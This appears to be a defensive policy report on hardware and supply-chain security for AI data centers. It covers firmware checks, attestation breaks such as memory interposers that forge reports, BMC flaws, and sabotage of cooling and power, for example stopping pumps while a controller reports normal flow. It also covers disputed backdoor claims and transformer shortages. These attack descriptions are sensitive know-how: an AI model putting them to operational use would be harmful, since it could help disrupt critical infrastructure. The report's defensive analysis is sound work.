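Firmware is much easier to check than circuits. The supplier calculates a hash of the approved firmware, a short value that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes, and cryptographically signs the hash. The buyer reads the firmware from the device, calculates its hash and compares it with the signed one. A site can automate this check for thousands of servers, and it catches any change made after the supplier signed the hash.

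A matching hash doesn't show that the signed firmware is safe. A supplier could sign firmware containing a backdoor, willingly or because an attacker had broken into its systems, and the hash would still match. It would also match if the firmware had an accidental bug. Publishing the firmware only partly helps. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the technology company Ritual, criticizes Google for publishing signed firmware for some of its protected cloud machines without the source code. Customers can confirm that they have Google's version, but they can't tell what it does without reverse-engineering it.

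If the buyer relies on a device's own software to copy its firmware for inspection, altered firmware could return an unaltered copy. Reading the memory chip directly, or through a separate security chip, is more reliable, but some devices, including many cheap controllers, provide no practical way to do either.

Secure start-up repeats the check every time a server is switched on. It begins with a root of trust, a small component whose code nobody can change after manufacture. The root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If someone has altered a file, the server either fails to start or reverts to a clean copy. Guo and Tomlinson consider this effective against attacks on UEFI, the software that starts a server's hardware and loads its operating system.

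Secure start-up has the same weakness as the comparison, since it accepts anything with a valid signature. It may also accept an old signed version with known flaws, unless the device records the lowest version it should run. Secure start-up checks software as the software loads, so it can miss an attack on a server that is already running. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reported a memory-handling bug in UEFI software that attackers could use against servers, and properly signed code can contain this kind of bug.

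Changes to the hardware can defeat the whole sequence of start-up checks, because the checks depend on privileges that the hardware enforces. In the processor that Dorschel and colleagues modified, ordinary software could have bypassed the checks.

### Attestation

Attestation lets another computer check the server remotely, whereas in secure start-up the server checks itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation works on a current AI server. When protected software starts, the Intel processor measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to Intel. The GPU produces its own signed report. A remote computer verifies both, and the GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after the reports pass.

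In remote attestation, a server sends a signed report of the firmware it is running. The technique is part of confidential computing, which encrypts data in memory so that even the company running the server can't read it. Attestation works at scale: a buyer such as a cloud company can request a report from every server each morning and spot any machine with the wrong firmware. But a report can be trusted only if its signing key is secure, and since 2025 researchers have found several ways to steal or misuse these keys.

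*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The researchers built it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They then extracted a signing key from an Intel server with all its security updates, which let them sign false reports for machines with no protection. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own while running GPU work unprotected.

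A year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper attack, using a device that costs $159 in parts and that an attacker can install in minutes. The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel servers, the researchers used it to get a backdoored machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. It also interferes with protected machines on AMD servers.

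Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their security claims, and Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change that. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Many servers now in use will therefore probably remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

Other attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's protected machines that lets whoever controls the host server read the machines' memory or forge valid reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software can extract a root secret used for attestation from Milan chips, an older generation of AMD server chips. An outsider would first need deep control of the server, but a cloud company already has that control, and a supplier could gain it by altering the firmware.

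How serious these attacks are depends on who can reach the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance make a physical attack at a large cloud company hard to carry out unnoticed. That is reasonable for equipment that arrives clean, but De Meulemeester and colleagues list supply chain tampering as one possible route. Someone could add the device or swap a memory module before delivery, and security at the data center would not prevent that. A quick look at the memory slots during unpacking should reveal an added circuit board, though an altered memory module would be harder to spot.

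A valid report may also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of connecting to protected servers. An attacker could redirect a connection so that the customer verified a legitimate server but sent data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

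Buyers can respond by checking which machine is reporting as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing specific processors in secure locations and withholding secrets from all others. A company with its own data center could build the list as it unpacks its servers. Intel has also designed a way for a site's operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools weren't yet available, according to the Ritual employee's post.

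Both methods rely on stored keys or identifiers, so a stolen key can still undermine them. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) instead identify a GPU by its physical characteristics. They recognised the same GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A system for a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to tell far more chips apart, and keep doing so as they aged.

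### BMC flaws and the management network

Once the servers are running, staff can monitor the BMCs. Normal traffic on the management network is fairly predictable. A few authorised computers send commands, and the BMCs return temperatures, power readings and logs. Staff should investigate if a BMC tries to contact another BMC or an internet address, or if its firmware changes outside a planned update.

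Monitoring can catch a device that passed every test at delivery but began to misbehave months later. It misses a device that sends nothing, such as one with a timer set to shut it down. It may also miss an attacker who has taken over an authorised computer, because the malicious commands come from a computer that is allowed to send them.

The AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085, shows how serious a BMC bug can be. An attacker could use it to install malware, change the firmware or damage the main board. It had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*. The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025 and AMI released a fix the same month, but each server maker then had to get the fix to its customers.

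On June 25, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives July 16 as the deadline for federal agencies to apply the fix or stop using the product. The catalogue entry is evidence that attackers use BMC flaws, but it doesn't identify the attackers or their victims, or show how often such attacks happen or whether any have hit an AI data center.

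In July 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw* (Plumb, 2026) reported that over 36,000 BMCs on the open internet had a flaw from about 2013. In August, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Its scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

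These counts cover all kinds of servers, and a well-run AI campus should have no BMCs on the open internet. Staff can confirm this by scanning from outside the network, which is one of the cheapest checks available. They should scan from inside too, since an attacker who gets into one server may be able to reach the BMCs of others.

Harris and Harris wanted a BMC simple enough to audit, and open-source firmware is a step in that direction because anyone can read it. But in September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed that OpenBMC, the main open-source option, had flaws that let attackers bypass the login and gain extra privileges. Public code makes bugs easier for everyone to find, including attackers, so its benefit depends on how quickly operators install fixes.

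Unpatched firmware in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) gives an attacker much of the access that the secret chip alleged by Bloomberg would have provided. A buyer who X-rays boards for such chips but takes six months to update its BMCs therefore has its priorities backwards.

### What an altered transceiver could do

Optical transceivers are much harder to use for spying than BMCs. Their small controller mainly handles settings and readings such as temperature, while separate signal-processing circuits carry the data. An 800-gigabit module carries 100 gigabytes a second. Even if a controller with one megabyte of memory had access to that traffic, it could hold only about ten microseconds of it.

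Cignal AI relies on such limits when it says that transceivers pose no real security risk. A terabyte of model weights could pass through a transceiver in ten seconds, but the transceiver couldn't store it and would have to send a copy out through the fibre or the switch, where monitoring might detect the extra traffic. A large model's weights are also usually spread across many machines, so one link may carry only a fraction of them. If the computers at each end encrypt the traffic, the transceiver can't read it, but could still record how much data moves and when.

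The limits are not absolute, however. In the early 2010s the test equipment company JDSU sold a transceiver that could copy selected packets and send them to a monitoring station over the same network. It worked at one gigabit per second, so an 800-gigabit version would have to process 800 times as much data in a package with little spare room or power. A spy could reduce the processing needed by copying only a small part of the traffic, such as login details. New firmware for the controller wouldn't be enough to do this, so the spy would probably need a custom signal-processing chip.

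AI data centers don't always encrypt all of their internal traffic. Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts the links between GPUs in a server, but operators don't always turn it on. They may also leave the traffic between racks unencrypted to keep it fast. They have the most reason to encrypt links that leave the building, because those are the most exposed.

An altered module could do more damage by disrupting the network. It could add errors that make a link keep resending data, which would slow a training run without stopping it. Engineers would probably suspect dirt or an ageing laser before tampering. Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of disruption, because a module can corrupt data it can't read.

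An altered module might also be used to attack the switch it plugs into, though this possibility is less discussed. The switch regularly reads information from each module, including its maker, model and temperature. If the switch's software handled unexpected values badly, an altered module might crash the switch or, at worst, run code on it. This would be more serious than anything the module could do alone, because the switch carries traffic from many links and has far more computing power. There is no public evidence that anyone has attacked an AI data center this way. Switch makers could test for the weakness by feeding their software malformed readings, and a fix would protect against altered modules from any country.

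For buyers, the evidence supports treating transceivers as a moderate sabotage risk and a low spying risk. (The FCC's proposed ban on Chinese modules also involves trade and supply.) A buyer can encrypt sensitive links, stop the modules from accepting firmware updates during normal use, and compare the firmware of a random sample from each batch. It can also put modules from different makers on parallel links, so a fault in one model would slow the network but not cut it off.

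## Protecting power, cooling and building controls

An attacker who can't get into the servers may still be able to stop them by disrupting the equipment that powers and cools them. WilmerHale lists cooling systems and building-management software among the likely targets of foreign adversaries. It also cites US agencies' warnings that state-sponsored hackers are already gaining access to infrastructure networks so they can use it in a crisis. Few of the controllers in this equipment can attest to their firmware as a server can, so operators depend more on limiting what each controller can reach and how much damage it can do.

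### From a command to the chips

The simplest way to cut the power is to give a protective relay a forged reading, so that it opens a circuit breaker as it would for a real short circuit. If the breaker is on the grid side of the UPS, the batteries take over and the generators start. If the breaker is between the UPS and the racks, the servers lose power at once.

Backup equipment works well when only the grid fails. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, generators kept basic cloud services running for roughly 12 hours, though some users had trouble reaching them, according to *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute. An attacker who has compromised the site's own equipment could disable the backup too, for example by making a battery's controller disconnect its cells as the grid fails.

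In the 2007 Aurora test, Idaho National Laboratory remotely destroyed a diesel generator by opening its breaker and closing it again when the machine was out of step with the grid. The grid then forced the heavy rotor back into step. Relays that check the timing before a breaker closes can prevent this. A data center needs them if its generators ever run in parallel with the grid or with each other.

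Building controls are a less obvious way to attack a data center. Some fire systems can cut the power to a hall, so a false alarm could stop thousands of servers. Hacked electronic locks could let an intruder in or keep technicians out of a pump room during a failure.

A sudden stop can also disturb the grid. If a 1,000 MW campus shut down within a minute, the surplus power would be two-thirds the size of the surplus in northern Virginia in 2024. Repeated swings in demand are another danger. Accelerators that train one model tend to work and pause together, so the site's demand rises and falls quickly. Batteries can smooth these swings, and speakers at FDD's May 2026 event said that many data centers now use batteries in daily operation and not only as backup. An attacker who controlled them could make the swings larger by charging the batteries whenever demand peaked.

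### A cooling failure, second by second

How long the chips can run without cooling depends on how much heat the nearby metal and liquid can absorb. If *C* is the heat needed to warm that material by one degree, Δ*T* is the rise the chips can tolerate, and *P* is the power they draw, the time available is:

*t* = *C* × Δ*T* / *P*

The table applies this to two failures in a liquid-cooled rack, with round numbers chosen for illustration.

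| Failure | What absorbs the heat | *C* | Δ*T* | *P* | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps stop | About a kilogram of copper and a little coolant on each chip | 0.5 kJ per °C | 40 °C | 1 kW | 20 seconds |
| Pumps run, but heat can't leave the building | 200 litres of coolant per rack | 840 kJ per °C | 20 °C | 120 kW | 140 seconds |

Suppose an altered controller stops the pumps but keeps reporting normal flow. After ten seconds the accelerators are 20 °C hotter, and after 20 seconds they reach their temperature limit. They have their own temperature sensors, so they slow down, which briefly delays overheating, and then switch off. Within about a minute, most of the hall has shut down and the training run has stopped.

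The chips would probably survive, because their built-in protection doesn't depend on the cooling controller. The main loss would be time. Engineers can resume the training run from its last saved state, but they shouldn't restart the hall until they know why the pumps stopped. If the controller's logs show normal flow throughout, finding out could take days.

### The part that can take orders

Emma Stewart, a grid engineer who spoke at the FDD event, pointed out that a computer can't communicate with a battery's electrolyte. The risk lies in the attached electronics, especially the battery management system, which contains many of the safety functions. A bad command there could cut the power or even start a fire, since lithium-ion batteries can ignite when mishandled.

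Stewart and two co-authors at Carnegie Mellon sort components into three tiers. They want domestic control of the most critical control layers, would buy the middle tier from allies, and would accept the rest from anywhere, including China. Battery management systems are in the top tier and solar panels are in the bottom one, though an attached inverter can move a panel up to the middle. The tiers reflect threat, how urgently the country needs the part, and whether making it brings industrial or geopolitical advantage, so a data center buyer shouldn't treat them as a pure ranking of risk.

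Stewart said that a battery container with a familiar American name can have exactly the same insides as a Chinese one. The name still matters, because the company on the label generally controls the firmware and communications. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery of FDD added that China makes 45% of the world's cellular modules, which connect equipment to mobile networks, and that many of them communicate with wherever they came from. A Western controller could easily contain a Chinese module.

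### Radios in inverters and batteries

In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. Utilities typically use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, but a hidden radio could bypass those firewalls, according to the part of the story carried by The Watch. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and only one of them described similar devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters couldn't determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*).

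The US Department of Energy (DOE) then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. It shared the results with the industry in January 2026 but didn't publish them. Groom reported for Reuters that the DOE found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions added on purpose. Two inverters differed from their documentation, and the DOE judged both differences unintentional and harmless. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) gives a likely reason for such differences: the documentation often lists only the communication features that are switched on.

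These results make widespread tampering less likely, but they can't rule out rare tampering. If 1% of inverters had a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them 74% of the time. Even with a perfect test, finding 30 clean units shows with 95% confidence only that less than about 10% of inverters have one. It is unclear whether the DOE examined the devices that Reuters' sources had described, and neither account of its analysis mentions inspecting batteries.

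In a separate case in 2025, the trade group Green Power Denmark reported suspicious components in imported energy equipment. It later ruled out a link to the American inverters and said the case didn't involve the solar sector.

Some had already treated the original story as fact before the DOE finished its analysis. In a December 2025 letter, the Office of Rep. Fulcher (2025) said Reuters had "revealed" undisclosed devices in inverters across the country, and Collins and Bronk also presented the radios as an established discovery. The FCC restricted foreign-made inverters six months after the analysis, as Touriño Jacobo reported in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (2026).

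That could still be consistent, because the DOE also said that any inverter with a communication function is a risk. A manufacturer with documented remote access to its inverters doesn't need a secret radio to reach them. The DOE thought that one compromised inverter was unlikely to affect the whole grid and that a coordinated attack on many sites would be harder to carry out. A large data center might be an easier target, since one update could reach hundreds of identical units at the same site.

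### The transformer that went to Sandia

In the summer of 2019, federal officials seized a large Chinese transformer at the Port of Houston and sent it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Jiangsu Huapeng had built it for the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that planned to install it at its Ault substation, near Denver. Jiangsu Huapeng's American representative said the company hadn't known what happened to the transformer after it arrived, according to Transformer Technology.

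*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the story in May 2020. Its sources thought officials suspected that someone had hidden malicious functions in the transformer's electronics, but the sources "didn't know whether any such alterations were found", as quoted by Alrich (2020), a blogger on grid security.

Two people have publicly said that a backdoor existed. Earlier that month Joe Weiss, a control systems specialist, had written that a utility found "hardware backdoors" in a Chinese transformer when testing it on delivery. Conway, Lee and Shearer (2020) rated the claim's credibility 0 out of 5 in *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7*, an analysis for the security training organisation SANS. On their scale, 0 means "cannot be determined", not "false". Weiss had named no source and given no technical details, and they couldn't tell whether this was the transformer from Houston. Weiss has since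 repeated the claim in Control Global's *Installed Chinese-made transformers can impact the grid today*.

The other claim is harder to dismiss because its source could have had access to the laboratory's findings. Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, said in a 2021 interview that the laboratory had found hardware that let "somebody in China" switch the transformer off. Mabee (2021) quotes the remark in *Complaint and Petition*, a request for federal rules on Chinese grid equipment. The quoted sentence doesn't explain how the hardware worked. A transformer's core and windings have no means of switching it off, so the device would probably have had to act through the transformer's monitor or send a signal to a breaker.

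The DOE doesn't appear to have published what Sandia found. SecurityInfoWatch's *The U.S. electric industry is not responding to cyber-vulnerable Chinese equipment* says the results were highly classified. In 2021, David Jonas Bardin, a former DOE official, asked the department to say, at least in general terms, whether the inspection had justified the seizure.

*Follow Up Comments of David Jonas Bardin* (2021) also states that another large Chinese transformer was running at Ault. This is weak evidence against a serious discovery. Officials who had found a remote switch in one transformer would have had a strong reason to disconnect the other, though they could instead have removed its electronics and left it running.

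### Batteries at a Marine base

In December 2023 the utility Duke Energy disconnected CATL batteries at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, and later decided to remove them. Members of Congress had objected to CATL, which denied that its batteries were a security threat. Nobody has publicly reported finding a hidden device or malicious code in them.

Stewart seems to have been referring to this case when she described a base that removed a battery after "discovering" where it came from, although people there had already posed for a picture in front of the maker's name. Montgomery linked the episode to a report by Craig Singleton, a colleague at FDD. The removal shows how buyers react to a Chinese name, but it is not evidence of tampering. It also suggests nobody had considered the battery's origin before installing it.

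### Seven protections, in order

Operators can protect this equipment without settling any of these cases. The steps below use a cooling system as the main example. Their order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones.

The first step is to take an inventory. Conway and colleagues advise utilities to list their transformers by maker and purchase date, then compare the list with the substations that matter most. A data center could do the same for every pump controller, recording which halls it serves and how it communicates. Staff should check the devices as well as the manuals, because EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, warns that a device may have features and communications that its user can't see.

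The operator can then remove the vendor's remote access. The DOE recommends disabling any communication function that a site doesn't need, though contracts sometimes let manufacturers keep access for warranty or safety reasons. Conway and colleagues also suggest regular surveys for unknown wireless signals. These can find an active radio but could miss one that transmits only when someone contacts it.

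Separate networks limit what an intruder can reach. Conway and colleagues give the example of a transformer monitor that sends readings to an office network for maintenance planning. If the monitor has no link to the control network and can't operate the transformer, an intruder who uses a backdoor in it can falsify readings but can't switch anything off. Each hall's cooling should also have its own network, so that one bad command can't stop every pump on the campus.

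Local manual control lets staff run the pumps when they no longer trust the software, but they can't get to a pump room in 20 seconds. The pumps therefore also need an automatic fallback that doesn't use the controller, such as a wired circuit that runs them at full speed when the flow drops. Manual control is more useful over the following hours, if staff have practised it.

Updates need checking before installation, as they do for servers. Stewart said that some larger utilities require equipment to run firmware they made themselves, but that vendors don't always allow it. Phoebe Benich, another Carnegie Mellon author, suggested that hyperscalers could develop more secure firmware for their own sites without waiting for a government standard. A CISA official asked who would write the new software and whether buyers would simply depend on a different vendor. Stewart replied that a few companies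 now supply such software for defence, but that it will take time.

Independent sensors reveal when a controller is reporting false readings. A cheap flow meter and thermometer from another maker, wired to a separate alarm, would expose the false readings in the example within seconds. Conway and colleagues rank extra sensor security below their other recommendations because they expect attackers to come in through the network. That ranking makes sense for thousands of substation sensors, but adding a few independent ones to a cooling loop costs so little that a data center has no reason to wait.

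Spare capacity gives operators time if all other protections fail. For a 10 MW hall, a tank holding about 143 cubic metres of cool water could absorb ten minutes of heat while warming by 10 °C. It would help only while the pumps ran, so spare pumps should have controllers from a different maker than the main pumps' controllers. Preparing for long supply cutoffs with stockpiles and second suppliers is a separate problem.

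### Isolate or replace

Isolation is usually faster and cheaper than replacement, and it works on equipment from any country. It also protects against accidental flaws, which a new supplier's product might have too. Replacement requires a better product to be available. Stewart counted about 71 Chinese vendors in the market for power electronics and grid components, but only three from the United States and friendly countries, so replacement could leave many sites with the same flaws.

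The speakers also opposed blanket bans. Benich argued that such bans distract from the parts that matter and let China portray real security concerns as protectionism. The Chinese embassy has already accused Washington of "overstretching" national security with its plans for inverters (Ma, 2026, *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*).

Collins and Bronk make the strongest case for replacement. They argue that no software patch can remove a backdoor built into hardware, so the only fix is to "rip and replace" the equipment, which they expect to be too expensive in many cases. Isolation can fail if the backdoor uses a hidden radio or a timer. It also takes constant work, because one contractor who plugs in a mobile modem to save a trip can undo it.

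Even equipment that has not been tampered with loses some security benefits when it is fully isolated. Benich pointed out that modern networked devices can report problems, receive patches quickly and leave records for investigators, whereas attackers have often got in where older equipment was later connected to networks. A one-way link that sends readings out but lets no commands in would keep the monitoring, although staff would have to install patches by hand.

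Operators can often replace part of a device instead of the whole device. Stewart described keeping the hardware of a Chinese battery system while changing its firmware and software. This would address malicious code and unwanted remote access, but not a hidden radio with its own chip. Replacing the controller board as well would reduce the risk further while keeping the expensive cells.

The best choice therefore depends partly on when the operator makes it. Before a purchase, choosing a different controller may add little to the price, so the operator should avoid any controller it can't isolate. (An August 2026 executive order already bans imports of some foreign power equipment, according to Norman's *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks* (2026).) After installation, the operator should usually try isolation first. Full replacement makes sense for a device that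 won't run without its maker's servers, or that has an unexplained radio and controls something important.

### Sabotage outside a war

The specialists disagree about when anyone would use such access. The FDD speakers worried most about the first day of a war. Harry Krejsa, who moderated, noted that batteries and solar panels already in the United States would keep working if trade with China stopped, so the immediate danger would be hidden access that let China turn them off. Montgomery described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American infrastructure, as preparing the battlefield. As far as is publicly known, those hackers broke in over networks and didn't need altered equipment.

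Collins and Bronk argue that China could also threaten data centers in peacetime, by ordering a manufacturer to switch systems off or collect data about customers. Even unreliable power, they argue, could make an expensive data center uncompetitive. They cite the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which Chinese companies built. In 2017 its technicians found that the servers were sending large amounts of data to Shanghai every night. This is good evidence of peacetime spying but weak evidence of sabotage. Collins and Bronk also advise readers to assume that backdoors in Chinese technology are "a feature, not a bug", but their evidence, which includes the inverter story and Bloomberg's disputed reports on Supermicro, doesn't fully support that.

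Conway and colleagues doubt that a state would choose to hide an attack in equipment at all. They give three reasons:

- Attackers often make mistakes, which they can correct over a remote connection but not inside a finished device.
- Discovery would damage the exports that give the country income and influence.
- The device needs a trigger. A timer might go off at a useless moment, and a device that calls out for instructions is as easy to detect as an ordinary intrusion.

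They add that an unexplained part may just be a cheap counterfeit. In the attacks they reviewed, hackers instead worked remotely, spending more than a year in a Ukrainian utility's networks and three years in those of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

A war would weaken the argument about exports, because trade would probably stop anyway. But the manufacturer would have to install the device years earlier, in peacetime, and risk discovery the whole time. Setting the trigger in the factory would also be difficult, because nobody there knows when a future war will start. A cellular radio would solve this by letting someone trigger the device remotely, so an unexplained radio deserves more attention than most unexplained parts.

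A manufacturer with ordinary remote maintenance access avoids nearly all of these difficulties. The access is legal, customers expect it, and the manufacturer can wait until a crisis to misuse it. Closing remote maintenance connections would probably reduce the risk of sabotage more than searching every cabinet for a secret device.

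## Finding other suppliers and preparing for a cutoff

Testing and isolating equipment can't help a site whose transformer never arrives. Buyers can prepare for a cutoff by finding a second supplier, keeping spares, choosing designs that several factories can build, sharing reserves or helping pay for new factories. Some of these measures make tampering easier.

Suppose that in a given year each supplier of a part has a 10% chance of stopping deliveries and a 2% chance of shipping tampered units. If a buyer adds a second supplier with independent risks, the chance of losing both falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one ships tampered units rises to about 4%. If the buyer later drops the supplier it trusts less, the cutoff risk returns to 10%. Dropping that supplier could be worthwhile for a baseboard management controller (BMC), but for a plain transformer, which can't carry hidden code,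 the buyer loses a lot of protection against a cutoff and gains very little.

Different suppliers often share the same risks. Large transformers need a special steel for their cores, and Cleveland-Cliffs is its only American producer, according to Zhao's *US Grid Equipment Shortage Intensifies*, an article in Chinese. If Cleveland-Cliffs stopped producing it, two American factories that use domestic steel could both stop too. Leaving one country can also deepen reliance on another. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reports that the United States still imports more than 95% of its servers and that Taiwan alone supplies $86 billion of computer equipment. A blockade of Taiwan would now probably do far more damage than a Chinese ban on server exports.

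### How long buyers wait

The most quoted wait times for transformers come from a Wood Mackenzie survey, which found averages of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) presented these averages as current in August, but Zhao dates the survey to the second quarter of 2025. Newer accounts don't suggest much improvement. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026), published in November, reports that an order can take more than three years.

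The evidence for other equipment is weaker. *AI Hype Meets Hardware Crunch* (2026) gives the only specific range for switchgear, but that range also covers transformers. The estimates below for turbines and engines that generate power on site come from a law firm's guide, Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*.

| Equipment | Wait from order to delivery |
|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average in mid-2025; over three years for some orders |
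| Transformers for power plants | 144 weeks on average in mid-2025 |
| Switchgear | 18 to 36 months |
| Large gas turbines | Two to four years |
| Reciprocating engines | One to three years |

Batteries are different because factories make them as standard modules. A buyer probably has less reason to worry about a long wait for delivery than about whether China will keep selling them.

It is harder to say how much longer than normal the transformer waits are, because sources give different figures for earlier waits, presumably for transformers of very different sizes. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, cites an average of about 50 weeks in 2021. Zhao gives 12 to 16 weeks as normal before the pandemic, and Digital Watch gives 24 to 30 months for high-power units before 2020.

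Rich buyers order equipment early. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed an agreement to supply Microsoft with power from them, according to Global Data Center Hub. Smaller developers can rarely afford to do this, and every speculative order lengthens the queue for other buyers.

### What could run short by 2030

RAND studied which electrical equipment AI data centers need, where its supply chains are vulnerable, and how those vulnerabilities affect the grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. It warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, and that trouble buying equipment could slow the projects meant to prevent those shortfalls.

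In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Johns Hopkins researchers Yao and Dvorkin (2026) estimate the gap between the grid equipment the United States will need and what manufacturers can supply. They projected how much equipment the country will need each year, including replacements for old units. They then calculated how many tons of copper, steel and other materials this would take, and compared that with what manufacturers could probably get. They used materials as a stand-in for factory capacity because manufacturers keep much of their production data private.

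They found no shortage in 2025 or 2026, but copper limits supply from 2027. With moderate growth in demand, about 50% of the need for data center transformers and 65% of the need for uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) goes unmet that year. With high growth, the supply of grid transformers also falls 14.5% short in 2030. That shortfall grows to 25% if the country loses 70% of the materials it gets from less predictable trading partners.

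Yao and Dvorkin's data center results depend heavily on their assumption that scarce materials go first to grid transformers, then to power generation equipment, and last to data centers and car chargers. The market may do the opposite. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* that Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium". If so, data centers will get more of their equipment than the study implies, and small utilities will get less.

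The 25% figure isn't an estimate of what would happen if China stopped selling transformers, because the scenario removes raw materials and not finished equipment. (Tuddenham also gives 36% as the gap for everything except transformers in this scenario. In the study, it is the gap for all the equipment together.)

Raising the copper supply by 6.75% would cut the total equipment shortage in 2030 only from 28.5% to 26%, because steel would then become the limit. Golden similarly argues in *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem* that even with unlimited transformers and gas turbines, a shortage of converters and inverters would remain.

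Getting more out of existing transformers looks more promising. Utilities could use live readings to load them closer to their true limits. If this reduced the number of new transformers needed by 10%, the 2030 transformer gap would fall from 14.5% to 5%. However, it would also add communicating electronics to the transformers, so the sensors would need one-way links.

### Were half of 2026's data centers delayed or cancelled?

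The claim that shortages would delay or cancel about half of the US data centers planned for 2026 goes back to a February report by Sightline Climate, a data company. Sightline counted 140 large projects worldwide, with at least 16 GW of capacity, and expected 30% to 50% to be late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). It attributed the delays to limited power and local opposition as well as missing equipment. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline was tracking only nine cancelled projects.

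On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures in a story about dependence on Chinese electrical parts. About 12 GW of capacity was due in the United States in 2026, and only around a third was under construction. According to Digital Watch's summary of the story, close to half of the planned projects would be "delayed or cancelled". The headline of TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* then presented this as fact, calling nearly half "canceled or delayed". A global forecast, mostly about delays with several causes, had become a claim about American projects whose completion could depend on Chinese parts.

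Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, rejected the claim in June. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks sites through satellite images and local filings. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased sites changed by less than 5%. They reported that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, more than Sightline counted for the whole country.

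SemiAnalysis sells forecasts that compete with Sightline's, but its examples are persuasive. One developer announced a 5 GW campus that would partly open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. That project was unlikely to open on time even if transformers were available. Real delays had various causes. Late deliveries from suppliers stretched the first phase of a New Jersey site from four months to six, and installation then took longer still. SemiAnalysis expects an Oracle campus in New Mexico to slip to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline.

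Construction has continued since then. Data centers' purchases from Hubbell, an electrical equipment supplier, have risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*, 2026). Some capacity is late, including the leased sites that led Microsoft to cut its spending forecast in October, but delays are common in this industry. Sightline found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late and that another 10% had quietly changed their target dates (Semafor, *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages*, 2026). A full count for 2026 won't be possible until the year is over.

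### Three sources of transformers

Several companies are building or expanding transformer factories in the United States. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) describes Hitachi Energy's plant in Mississippi, and *The Machine Behind AI*, an online book, covers the others.

| Company | Location | Investment | Production starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy | North Carolina | $150 million | Early 2027 |
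| Eaton | South Carolina | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy | Virginia | $457 million | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy | Mississippi | $528 million | 2029 |

These plants will do little for sites that open before 2028, and they won't make every size. The largest units from Mississippi will handle 160 megavolt-amperes, so a campus as big as New Carlisle would need at least eight. Those units will work at no more than 230 kilovolts, but many lines that could feed such a campus run at 345 or more.

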